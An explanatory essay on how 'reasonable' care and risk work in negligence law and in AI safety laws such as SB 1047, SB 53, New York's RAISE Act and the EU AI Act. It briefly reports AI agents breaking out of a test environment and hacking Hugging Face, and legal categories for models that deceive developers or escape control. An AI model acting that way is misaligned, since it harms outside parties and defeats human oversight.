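# What "reasonable" means in AI safety law and who decides

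## What does "reasonable" mean in law?

Legislators and judges use the word "reasonable" to require proper care without listing in advance everything that such care involves. Reasonable care is the care that a reasonable person or company would take in the same circumstances. An unreasonable risk is one too great to accept, given its likelihood, its severity and the cost of reducing it. Courts have applied both terms to drivers, landowners and manufacturers for generations, and legislators have borrowed them for artificial intelligence (AI) safety laws, often without saying which precautions are enough.

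The definitions that come with AI bills explain little about what "reasonable" means. SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models that the state's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains reasonable care as the care that a reasonable person would have taken in a similar situation, and an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person "would not find reasonable". These definitions are circular, but the summary also points to tort law, the law of civil wrongs, under which developers already owe reasonable care to the people they might injure. The meaning of "reasonable" therefore has to come from tort law, and above all from the tort of negligence.

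The word has other legal uses, which Zipursky (2015), in *Reasonableness In and Out of Negligence Law*, sorts into families. A reasonable price is one that is not excessive. American antitrust law forbids only unreasonable restraints of trade, and the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. In some uses the word refers to a single best point, and in others to a range of acceptable conduct. This could matter for AI because SB 1047 used both "reasonable" and "unreasonable". A duty of reasonable care might require more than a ban on unreasonable risk, which might permit anything within the acceptable range. Zipursky raises this possibility but doubts that the choice between the two words reflects a difference in strictness.

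### The elements of a negligence claim

Negligence is the civil wrong of causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The starting point in American law is that people who suffer an injury bear its cost themselves. To move that cost onto someone else, as Jaeger, in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (2025), sets out, a plaintiff must generally prove four elements:

- **Duty:** the defendant owed the plaintiff an obligation to act with care.
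- **Breach:** the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care, meaning the level of care that the law requires in the case.
- **Causation:** the breach brought about the harm.
- **Damage:** the plaintiff suffered an actual injury or loss.

A negligence claim fails if any element is missing. A company therefore owes nothing in negligence, however careless it is, if its carelessness hurts nobody.

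Duty is often easy to establish in cases of physical harm, because anyone whose conduct creates a risk of such harm must generally take reasonable care. California's Civil Code codifies this rule by making everyone responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) treats that provision as the existing law for AI developers and users too. The committee was analysing a bill to stop defendants from arguing that an AI system had caused the harm autonomously. It noted that plaintiffs would still have to establish every element of their claims even if the bill removed that defence. Most of the argument in such cases is likely to be about causation and breach, which depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care.

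### The reasonable person

In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837, a landowner built a haystack near the edge of his property. Badly stacked hay can ferment and catch fire, and people repeatedly warned him about the stack over five weeks. He had insurance and said he would chance it. The hay ignited, and the fire destroyed his neighbour's cottages. His lawyer argued that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly and used his best judgment, since nobody should be liable for lacking "the highest order of intelligence". H2O's *The Modern Negligence Standard*, a chapter of an open-access law casebook, reprints Chief Justice Tindal's rejection of that argument. He said a standard based on each person's judgment would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", so the jury had to compare the landowner's conduct with that of a man of ordinary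 prudence.

Lawyers call this an objective test. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defended it in 1881 by arguing that a clumsy man's slips trouble his neighbours as much as negligent ones would. So a company can breach its duty even though its engineers sincerely believed their safeguards were adequate, if a reasonable company would have seen that they were not.

Courts do make some allowances. They do not hold children to the adult standard, and they compare a blind pedestrian with a reasonably careful person who cannot see and so uses a cane, a guide dog or a companion. But they expect more of people with special knowledge or skill. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Ronald J. Dakter v. Dale L. Cavallino* (2015), the defendant was a professional truck driver, and the trial judge had told jurors to measure him against a reasonable driver with the knowledge that holders of commercial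 licences possess. He objected that this raised the standard of care. The Wisconsin courts disagreed, because the standard was still reasonable care under the circumstances, and an ability to avoid injury that most people lack was one of those circumstances. In practice, such a defendant has to do more than an amateur would, though both are held to "reasonable care". An AI developer, whose staff may know more about a model's dangers than anyone outside the company, is compared with a reasonable developer that has the same knowledge.

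### Likelihood, severity and burden

The reasonable person is imaginary, so whoever applies the test needs criteria. The usual American source is the Restatement of Torts, a summary of case law from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts often follow it but don't have to. Section 3 of the third Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm (2010), which H2O's *Breach of Duty* reproduces, defines negligence as a failure to exercise reasonable care under all the circumstances. The primary factors it lists are the foreseeable likelihood that the conduct will result in harm, the foreseeable severity of that harm, and the burden of precautions that would eliminate or reduce the risk. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person would have anticipated that kind of harm at the time of the conduct.

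Judge Learned Hand had put the same considerations into algebra six decades earlier, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, carrying flour, was moored at a pier in New York Harbor with five more barges tied outside it. Two men from a tug that had come to move a nearby vessel readjusted the lines holding the row to the pier, and the lines gave way. The six barges drifted off together until the *Anna C* struck a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the *Anna C* afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because its attendant (the "bargee") had gone ashore the evening before. It sank with its cargo.

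The men who had handled the lines were plainly at fault. What remained in dispute was whether the barge's owner should bear some of the loss for leaving her unattended. Hand went through a century of decisions about absent bargees and found no general rule in them. There could not be one, he reasoned, because an owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable when

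B < P × L

This is the Hand formula. Hand introduced it tentatively ("possibly it serves to bring this notion into relief") and used it to organise the facts, without putting numbers into it. The danger rises when a storm threatens or when crews are constantly shifting barges in a crowded harbour. But a barge "must not be the bargee's prison", so the burden includes what constant attendance would do to the life of the person on board. Hand concluded only that, in those waters and in wartime traffic, the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away.

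The owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking. It bore none of the damage from the collision itself because causation, a separate element from breach, was missing. The men on the lines would have ignored a bargee's protests even if he had been there.

### Why the comparison is marginal

Few precautions remove a risk altogether, so the cost of a precaution has to be compared with the part of the expected loss that it would remove. A literal reading of the formula can miss this. Pandya's *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care* bases the comparison on what the precaution costs, how much it changes the probability of the accident, and how much it reduces the loss if the accident happens anyway. If the precaution changes only the probability, from P₀ to P₁, the test becomes B < (P₀ − P₁) × L.

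Suppose a company runs a 2% risk of causing a $10 million loss, so the expected loss is $200,000. A $50,000 precaution would cut the risk to 0.5% and the expected loss to $50,000. Under this test, reasonable care requires the precaution because it costs less than the $150,000 reduction in expected loss.

Another possible precaution would cost $45,000 and cut the remaining risk from 0.5% to 0.1%. This would reduce the expected loss from $50,000 to $10,000, so the precaution would cost $5,000 more than it saves. Someone who misread the formula might still require it, because $45,000 is less than the $50,000 expected loss that remains without it. Assessing the two precautions as a package would hide the problem. Together they cost $95,000 and save $190,000, but the first accounts for $150,000 of that saving and costs $50,000.

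In a real example that Jaeger recounts, the Zapata Corporation lost money when a bank paid forged cheques drawn on the company's account. Zapata argued that the bank should have inspected every signature instead of a small random sample. Full inspection would have cost about $125,000 more a year and caught few if any additional forgeries. The federal appeals court ruled for the bank in 1988. The bank's total forgery losses did not matter, because the extra inspections would hardly have reduced them.

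The formula also does not specify whose costs count as the burden. Perry (2024) imagines a bus that could spare pedestrians $500 in expected harm by slowing down, at a cost of $50. On those figures, the driver should slow down. But if the passengers are doctors on their way to a hospital, and their late arrival costs patients $480, slowing down costs $530 in total and society is better off if the bus keeps its speed. Perry argues that the traditional definition of negligence leaves out this cost to outsiders and so can penalise drivers for making the better choice. The same problem can arise with any widely used product, because a safeguard may cost its users more than it costs the manufacturer.

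### What people owe each other

Many tort scholars object to the Hand formula itself rather than to its inputs. Zipursky argues that breach concerns "a kind of person", the reasonably prudent one, and that it was a mistake to turn it into a question about acceptable levels of risk. He describes reasonableness in terms of "moderation and mutuality", meaning a moderate degree of care that people can expect from one another. Kantian scholars go further. As Jaeger explains their view, people are free and equal, and nobody may impose a significant risk on others without their consent. The strictest of them treat the cost of avoiding such a risk as irrelevant. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the 'Hand Formula'*, argues that legal academics invented the test that weighs total risk against total benefit, and that it matches neither ordinary people's understanding of negligence nor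 what courts do.

According to *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* (Atiq, 2026), Ford left an $11 part out of the Pinto that would have helped prevent deadly explosions. In the litigation of the 1970s, it defended the choice by calculating that fitting the part to every car would have cost $137 million, against $49.5 million in expected harm. On those figures B exceeds PL, so the omission was reasonable under the Hand formula, but the jury found Ford negligent.

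Keating (2015), in *Must the Hand Formula Not Be Named?*, offers the best reply, partly because he concedes so much. He agrees with Zipursky that negligence law is about the precautions people owe each other, but denies that the formula conflicts with this. Anyone deciding whether a precaution was due will naturally consider how likely the harm was, how grave it would have been and how hard it was to avoid. This reasoning becomes economic only if one also assumes that every harm and every burden can be measured on one scale, and Hand himself rejected that assumption. In one opinion he called attempts to quantify the factors "illusory", useful at most for showing which of them decides a given case. In another he wrote that the decision involves a "choice between incommensurables", which is why it goes to a jury.

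Keating also thinks that the two ways of talking suit different cases. When a person does something plainly foolish on one occasion, as the owner of the haystack did, everyone knows what the right precaution was, and the argument is about whether it is fair to expect it of him. The Hand factors are most useful when an organisation runs a risk repeatedly and has time to plan. Training and releasing AI models is mostly planned in this way, so the three factors are likely to matter there even if one doubts the algebra.

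Atiq would keep the formula but compare individuals before adding anything up. The comparison is between the heaviest burden the precaution would place on any one person and the greatest expected loss any one person would face without it. In the Pinto case, that means comparing an $11 cost to a buyer with a risk of burning to death, which would explain the verdict.

In many cases, the economic and Kantian readings of "reasonable" lead to the same answer. When a precaution costs little and would prevent grave harm, an economist and a Kantian will both condemn a company that skipped it. They disagree about precautions that cost more in total than they save but would protect a few people from death or serious injury. A developer that defends a release by pointing to its large total benefits is relying on the economic reading, and it should not assume that a jury will share it.

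### Rules and standards

When Hand refused to lay down a general rule about bargees, he faced a choice that legislators also face, between rules and standards. A rule, such as "drive no faster than 65 miles an hour," fixes in advance what people must do. A standard, such as "drive no faster than is reasonable," states an aim and leaves its application to judgment in each case, so whoever enforces it has to find out about conditions such as fog and traffic.

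Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, and adjudicators give a standard much of its content afterwards. Rules are therefore typically more expensive to write, while standards tend to be more expensive for people to interpret when planning and for courts to apply later. Kaplow treats detail as a separate question, since both rules and standards can be simple or complicated. "Reasonable care" is a standard with very little detail, and people disagree about whether AI needs a more detailed one.

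### Who decides

Much of a standard's content is settled only when it is applied, so it matters a great deal who applies it. In the United States, several institutions share the job. The legislature either writes the word "reasonable" into a statute or leaves the matter to the common law, which judges have developed case by case. In a negligence suit, the judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty, and the jury, given brief and general instructions, decides whether the defendant breached it. The Restatement defends the jury's role partly because several minds are better than one and partly because jurors bring the community's values with them. In England and Wales, a judge sitting alone decides nearly all negligence claims.

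American judges also keep some control over breach, because the question goes to the jury only where reasonable minds could differ. Two Pennsylvania cases in H2O show where that line can fall. In one, a nearly blind salesman who walked without a cane fell into a trench in the pavement. A jury found for him, but the appeal judges overturned the verdict and held that he had been careless of his own safety as a matter of law. In the other, a blind man who had been tapping the ground with his cane fell into an open cellarway. He kept his verdict, because whether he had made a reasonable effort was for the jury to decide.

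States differ on whether the judge or the jury decides if a harm was foreseeable. Under the third Restatement, as Steenson (2023) explains, the court settles questions of policy when it rules on duty and leaves foreseeability to the jury as part of breach. Connecticut's courts instead treat foreseeability as a threshold question about duty, so a judge can end a case before a jury hears it. A state's approach could make a large difference for a new technology, whose harms may have few precedents.

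Agencies and public lawyers have a role when a statute gives them one. An agency may publish guidance on what it thinks the law requires, which does not bind the public as a regulation does. It may also have the power to make binding regulations or bring enforcement cases. Under SB 1047, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a state agency would have issued voluntary safety guidance and binding rules for auditors, and developers would have had to consider the guidance when choosing their safeguards. The state's Attorney General could have sued a developer for failing to comply. Only a court could have ordered fines, damages or a change in the developer's conduct, and if the developer contested the case, the court would have had to decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

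## Where do AI safety laws use the word, and for what?

AI laws and bills use "reasonable" and related words for four purposes, and what a developer has to do depends on which of these purposes the words serve in a given text.

A duty of reasonable care governs conduct. The final text of California's vetoed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" before releasing a model. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 also used "reasonable care," but to address discrimination by automated decision systems.

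Unreasonable risk is a level of danger that the law forbids. In June 2025 the New York legislature passed a bill that barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Whether a release violates such a ban depends on how dangerous it is, and only indirectly on how careful the developer was.

"Reasonably foreseeable" limits which harms a developer has to consider. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The phrase doesn't specify how much they must do about each harm.

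Under SB 53, the California law that followed SB 1047 in 2025, a developer is not liable for a false statement about its safety work if the statement "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

### Care and risk in the same bill

SB 1047 contained both a duty of care and a ban on unreasonable risk. It applied mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, where that computing power cost over $100 million. Its "critical harms" included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage also counted if they resulted from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

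Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, a document setting out its protections, its tests and the conditions for shutting the model down. The protections had to satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before release, the developer also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and make the model's actions traceable. A separate clause would have prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

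The duty and the ban usually have the same effect, because a careful developer does not release a model that it knows is too dangerous. Their effects can differ when the developer does not know. Suppose a company runs the best tests available, finds nothing alarming and releases a model that can in fact guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The company took reasonable care, but whether it broke the ban depends on whether "risk" means the actual danger or the danger a reasonable developer would have estimated.

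The bill did not settle whether the ban was stricter than the duty of care. *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, a June 2024 analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, offers some evidence that it was. The draft at the time told developers to "refrain" from release. The committee worried that this required a developer only to try its best, and rewrote the clause as a flat prohibition. If a developer could violate the ban despite trying its best, the ban looks like more than a second duty of care. But a court used to negligence law would be reluctant to judge a risk with hindsight. If it judged the risk as a reasonable developer would have estimated it beforehand, the ban would have added little. That would support Zipursky's doubt that the choice between "reasonable" and "unreasonable" changes how strict the law is.

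The legislature also narrowed the ban before passing the bill. In June, the clause covered an unreasonable risk that a model "can cause or enable" a critical harm. By August, the wording was "will cause or materially enable", so a remote contribution by the model no longer counted.

### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

Earlier drafts of SB 1047 required more than reasonable care. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyses the March 2024 version, in which a developer had to decide before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability. A hazardous capability was an ability to help someone cause mass casualties or comparable damage that would be significantly harder to cause without the model. The developer also had to rule out that the model would come close to such a capability, allowing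 for a reasonable safety margin and later modifications by experts.

A developer that could exclude all this was exempt from most of the other duties, while one that could not had to add safeguards, including the ability to shut the model down. Under this draft, a developer that wrongly declared its model safe in good faith still counted as compliant if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

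By June the wording had become "reasonable assurance". The Assembly committee removed the exemption for models declared safe and focused on the protocol, which had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined reasonable assurance only as something that "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

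The committee's amendments also removed a definition of "reasonably foreseeable" that had come with the exemption. A risk met the definition if, by the time of release, it had been identified by another developer of a comparable model, by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, the federal standards agency), by a proposed state Frontier Model Division, or by a testing or standards body that NIST or the division cited. This was much closer to a rule than the usual test of what a reasonable person would have anticipated. But the definition did not require the other developer to have published its finding, so a company could have been responsible for foreseeing a risk that only a competitor knew about.

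Assurance requires evidence that justifies some confidence that the model will be safe enough, while care concerns what the developer did. In a field with weak tests, a company could satisfy a duty of care by doing everything that anyone knows how to do, yet be unable to give the assurance because it still has no good grounds for confidence.

In August 2024, amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout SB 1047, on the ground that care is the most common standard in tort law. Opponents had often overstated the assurance requirement, and their claims probably contributed to the change. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) recounts claims that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of their model could cause a catastrophe, although the bill expressly stated that certainty was not required. The bill's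 sponsors gave a more practical reason for the change. Calvin, who worked for one of the co-sponsors, writes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody could foresee every potential harm.

Brookings judged that the likely result was "less rigor in safety and more certainty in the legal environment". It seems right about the loss of rigour, but the gain in certainty is easier to overstate. A developer can learn how courts reason from centuries of cases about carts, barges and cars, but not how many tests to run on a language model.

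The August text gave some help with that by listing four considerations for deciding whether a developer had exercised reasonable care:

- the quality of its protocol;
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol;
- whether the protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models;
- the quality and rigour with which it had investigated, documented and managed the risks.

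All four considerations were "relevant but not conclusive", so a good protocol would have helped a developer but not automatically protected it. The June draft had a similar list, but only for a state body to use in proposing model jury instructions. The August version put the considerations in the statute itself.

Revisions to the bill gave developers more discretion over whether to follow guidance. The March draft required developers without a safety determination to implement all "covered guidance", which included industry best practices as well as official advice. The final bill required them only to "consider" best practices and guidance from NIST, the state and other reputable bodies.

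### Did harm have to come first?

A duty of care in a private negligence suit has consequences only after someone is hurt. A statute can let a public official act earlier, and the argument over SB 1047 was as much about this power as about the wording of the duty.

Under the June draft, the Attorney General could seek penalties of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and up to 30% for later violations. These penalties could apply even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic (2024), which develops the Claude models, objected to this in a July 2024 letter. It argued that best practices in AI safety were still "the subject of original scientific research", and that the state could easily be wrong about which precautions worked. The company had found many ambiguities in its own safety policy when it first applied it to a product launch.

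The company proposed that developers publish a protocol, without the state prescribing its content. Before any harm occurred, the state would do little more than ensure that developers were honest, that they had a protocol and followed it, and that imminent catastrophes were prevented. After a catastrophe, the protocol's quality would help determine whether the developer had exercised reasonable care. The company accepted that developers should bear some liability for misuse. It said that a laptop manufacturer has no realistic way to stop a terrorist from using its product, but a developer can in principle train an AI system to refuse. It concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

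The legislature accepted part of this. Under the final text, the Attorney General could recover a penalty from a developer for unsafe conduct only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. For a first violation, the maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For later violations, it was 30%.

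The final bill, however, allowed injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something) without mentioning harm. Brookings therefore overstated the limit when it wrote that the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already occurred. The state could in theory have asked a court to stop a release because the developer had not taken reasonable care. This would have been hard because, as Calvin points out, California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

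In a second letter, sent to the governor on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) said it now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still thought that injunctions before harm could lead to overreach. It also noted that the bill's compulsory yearly audits covered every requirement, including the language about reasonable care. Long before a jury could consider the question, a private auditor would therefore have had to judge each year whether the developer had been careful enough.

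Both houses passed the bill in the last days of August, and the governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) did not discuss reasonable care in the veto message, so the veto should not be read as a judgment on whether a duty of reasonable care can work. He objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and computing power. In his view, it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system but left out smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He agreed that developers should adopt safety protocols and that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

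### California's second attempt

After the veto, the governor convened a working group on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, wrote SB 53 to carry out the group's recommendations, and the governor signed the bill on 29 September 2025. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, those that also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

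The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including the capability thresholds it uses to recognise danger, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors and its security for unreleased models. The bill contains no enforceable duty of reasonable care and no ban on unreasonable risk.

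SB 53 holds a company strictly to the safety commitments it publishes but demands little of their content. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill as not prescribing "any particular standards" for the disclosures. A company that promises to withhold any model above a certain threshold and then releases one has broken the law, even if the release was harmless. A rival that publishes and follows a much weaker threshold has complied, though a jury in a negligence case might think its precautions poor.

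The framework still does not have to address dangers that nobody could have anticipated. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk has to be both "foreseeable and material". It is the risk of a frontier model contributing materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons, certain unsupervised conduct such as a cyberattack, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

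The word "care" still appears in the law's findings, where the legislature says that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. That passage states an intention but imposes no duty, so the Attorney General cannot seek a penalty from a developer who falls short of it. A plaintiff's lawyer might quote it in a negligence case.

SB 53 uses "reasonable" in an exception to its rule against materially false or misleading statements. To qualify, a statement must have been made in good faith and been reasonable under the circumstances. Good faith depends on what the company honestly believed. Reasonableness is an objective test, the one that the owner of the haystack failed in *Vaughan v. Menlove*. If a company sincerely tells the public that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon, but has dismissed an outside tester's evidence that it can,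 the exception will probably not protect the company. The exception covers only statements, so a developer that fails to follow its framework cannot use it, even if the developer meant well.

The legislature added this exception late, along with other concessions to opponents. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the amendments also removed the requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually result in harm.

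This last change mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the episode did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

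SB 1047 had a wider definition. It would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. The hack might have qualified, but the state would have had to connect it with a critical harm. Wiener told the same outlet that the governor should have signed the earlier bill. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

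AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a serious argument for starting with disclosure, calling mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. But a reasonable-care duty is not a prescriptive rule, and its main advantage here is that it adapts to new facts without amendment. SB 53 omits the duty, which avoids the uncertainty but also gives up that adaptability.

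### New York's abandoned ban

Ziosi (2026) observes in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI policy in other states and abroad. New York had already followed SB 53's wording, but its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was closer to SB 1047 when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version required a written safety protocol and appropriate safeguards, and it prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, that the model caused or materially enabled through weapons of mass destruction or largely autonomous criminal conduct.

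New York's bill did not define "unreasonable risk" or require actual harm before enforcement. The Attorney General could have gone to court on the day a model launched and argued that it was too dangerous to deploy, even if its developer had been honest. The final version of California's SB 1047 largely withheld that power by making penalties depend on harm or an imminent threat.

Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill lacked specificity, but signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She signed the amended version, which omits the ban, on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York and California now require identical frameworks and use the same definition of catastrophic risk. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and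 $3 million for a later one.

The Attorney General will be able to sue over failures to publish or report, false statements and breaches of a developer's own framework. None of these claims requires the state to show that a model was too dangerous, so a developer's lawyers will find them easier to plan for. But the state has lost its clearest legal argument against a company that publishes an inadequate framework and then follows it.

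New York's law differs from California's in some ways. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can also make rules under the Act. The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours can start before the developer is sure an incident has occurred, once it has learned facts that establish a "reasonable belief" that one has. This is a modest use of the word, but it prevents a company from delaying its report by putting off a conclusion about what happened.

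Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. AEI groups it with California's and New York's laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Foreseeable misuse and acceptable risk in Europe

The EU's AI Act of 2024 borrows from European product safety law, under which manufacturers have long been expected to consider how people actually use their goods. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that is outside a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a company that sells software for planning staff rotas can expect some managers to use the output to judge employees' performance, and it cannot excuse itself by saying that the manual told them not to.

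The supplier of a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring or critical infrastructure, must run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The supplier must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks from the intended use, evaluate those that may emerge under reasonably foreseeable misuse, and then reduce these risks until it can judge what remains acceptable. The process covers only risks that the supplier can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information.

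The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind chatbots. Providers of the most capable ones must assess and mitigate systemic risks, a term that covers reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act does not define how much systemic risk is acceptable.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, fills part of this gap. It is voluntary, but providers that sign and follow it have a recognised way to show they comply with the Act. Signatories must decide in advance what level of systemic risk they will accept. They must describe measurable tiers of risk, defined partly by what a model can do, and explain why those tiers are suitable. They must also leave a safety margin to allow for the limits of their tests and safeguards. If the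 risk is not acceptable by these criteria, the provider has to add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or withhold the model.

This resembles the ban that New York dropped, but New York would have left a court to decide whether a risk was unreasonable. Under the Code, the company first sets its own limit on risk, and the European Commission's AI Office can examine both the limit and the reasons for it. SB 53 also lets the company write its own framework but requires it only to describe how it handles risk, whereas the Code requires it to commit to a stopping point and defend it. How demanding the Code proves will depend on whether the AI Office is willing to tell a provider that its chosen level of risk is too high.

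### A federal duty of care

The most important federal proposal of 2026 for the meaning of "reasonable" came from Senate talks on a duty of care for AI developers. It would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer had taken reasonable steps. The proposal shares SB 1047's open wording but uses a different procedure. In a negligence case, an injured person has to prove that the defendant was careless, whereas here the developer would have to produce the evidence, and the secretary could demand it before anyone was hurt.

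Such a power could matter a lot even if the secretary seldom used it, because a company that expects the demand will keep records of its tests and its reasons for rejecting further precautions. But unless Congress supplied criteria for "reasonable steps", the secretary would still have to develop them case by case, and a developer that disagreed would presumably ask a court to decide.

The table compares the main texts as they stood in December 2026.

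| Law or proposal | Wording | Main duty | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, final text | "Reasonable care"; "unreasonable risk" | Take care over protocols, testing and safeguards; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Attorney General | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat | Vetoed on 29 September 2024 |
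| California SB 53 | "Foreseeable and material risk"; "reasonable under the circumstances" as an excuse | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents; make no materially false statements | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 text | "Unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Keep a safety protocol; do not deploy at an unreasonable risk | Attorney General | $10 million, then $30 million | Superseded by the 2026 amendments |
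| New York RAISE Act, as amended | "Foreseeable and material risk"; "reasonable belief" as a trigger for reports | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents; file disclosure statements | Attorney General; office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" | Reduce risks until what remains is acceptable | National authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company | Originally due to apply from August 2026; the Commission proposed a delay in 2025 |
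| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | "Reasonably foreseeable negative effects"; acceptable risk in the Code of Practice | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | European Commission, through its AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties began in August 2025 |
| US Senate duty-of-care talks | "Reasonable steps" | Take reasonable steps and prove it on demand | Commerce secretary | Not settled | Proposal |

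## How is a jury told what reasonable care is?

In an American negligence trial, the judge instructs the jurors on reasonable care before they deliberate. Judges take most of the wording from pattern jury instructions, which are model texts that they adapt to each case. The part about care is usually a few sentences long and fits almost any defendant, so jurors in a case against an AI developer could hear much the same words as jurors in a skiing accident case.

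### Who writes the instructions

Before pattern texts spread, the wording of jury instructions depended heavily on the lawyers. In Illinois, judges could do little more than choose between the two sides' drafts, and lawyers slanted theirs or submitted so many that jurors got confused. *What Judges Tell Juries about Negligence* (Kelley and Wendt, 2002) traces the shift to pattern texts. Judges in Los Angeles published the first influential collection in 1938. An Illinois committee began another in 1956, and the state's supreme court then required trial judges to use the pattern text wherever it applied to the facts.

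California's current civil jury instructions, known as CACI, date from 2003. The Judicial Council of California's *Rule 10.58. Advisory Committee on Civil Jury Instructions* (2026) requires the committee that maintains them to include at least one appeal judge, one trial judge, one civil lawyer and one law professor, with judges in the majority. The committee's job is to put existing law into words an average juror can understand, and it has no power to change that law.

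The Judicial Council of California's *Rule 2.1050. Judicial Council jury instructions* (2023) strongly encourages judges to use the pattern instructions, but a judge may substitute wording that is more accurate and that jurors would understand. If no pattern instruction covers a subject, the judge's own version must be brief, impartial and "free from argument".

The lawyers still propose instructions, either pattern texts or their own. In Sacramento, each side submits a complete set on the first day of trial. The Sacramento County Public Law Library's *Jury Instructions* explains that a judge's improper refusal of an instruction can be a ground for appeal.

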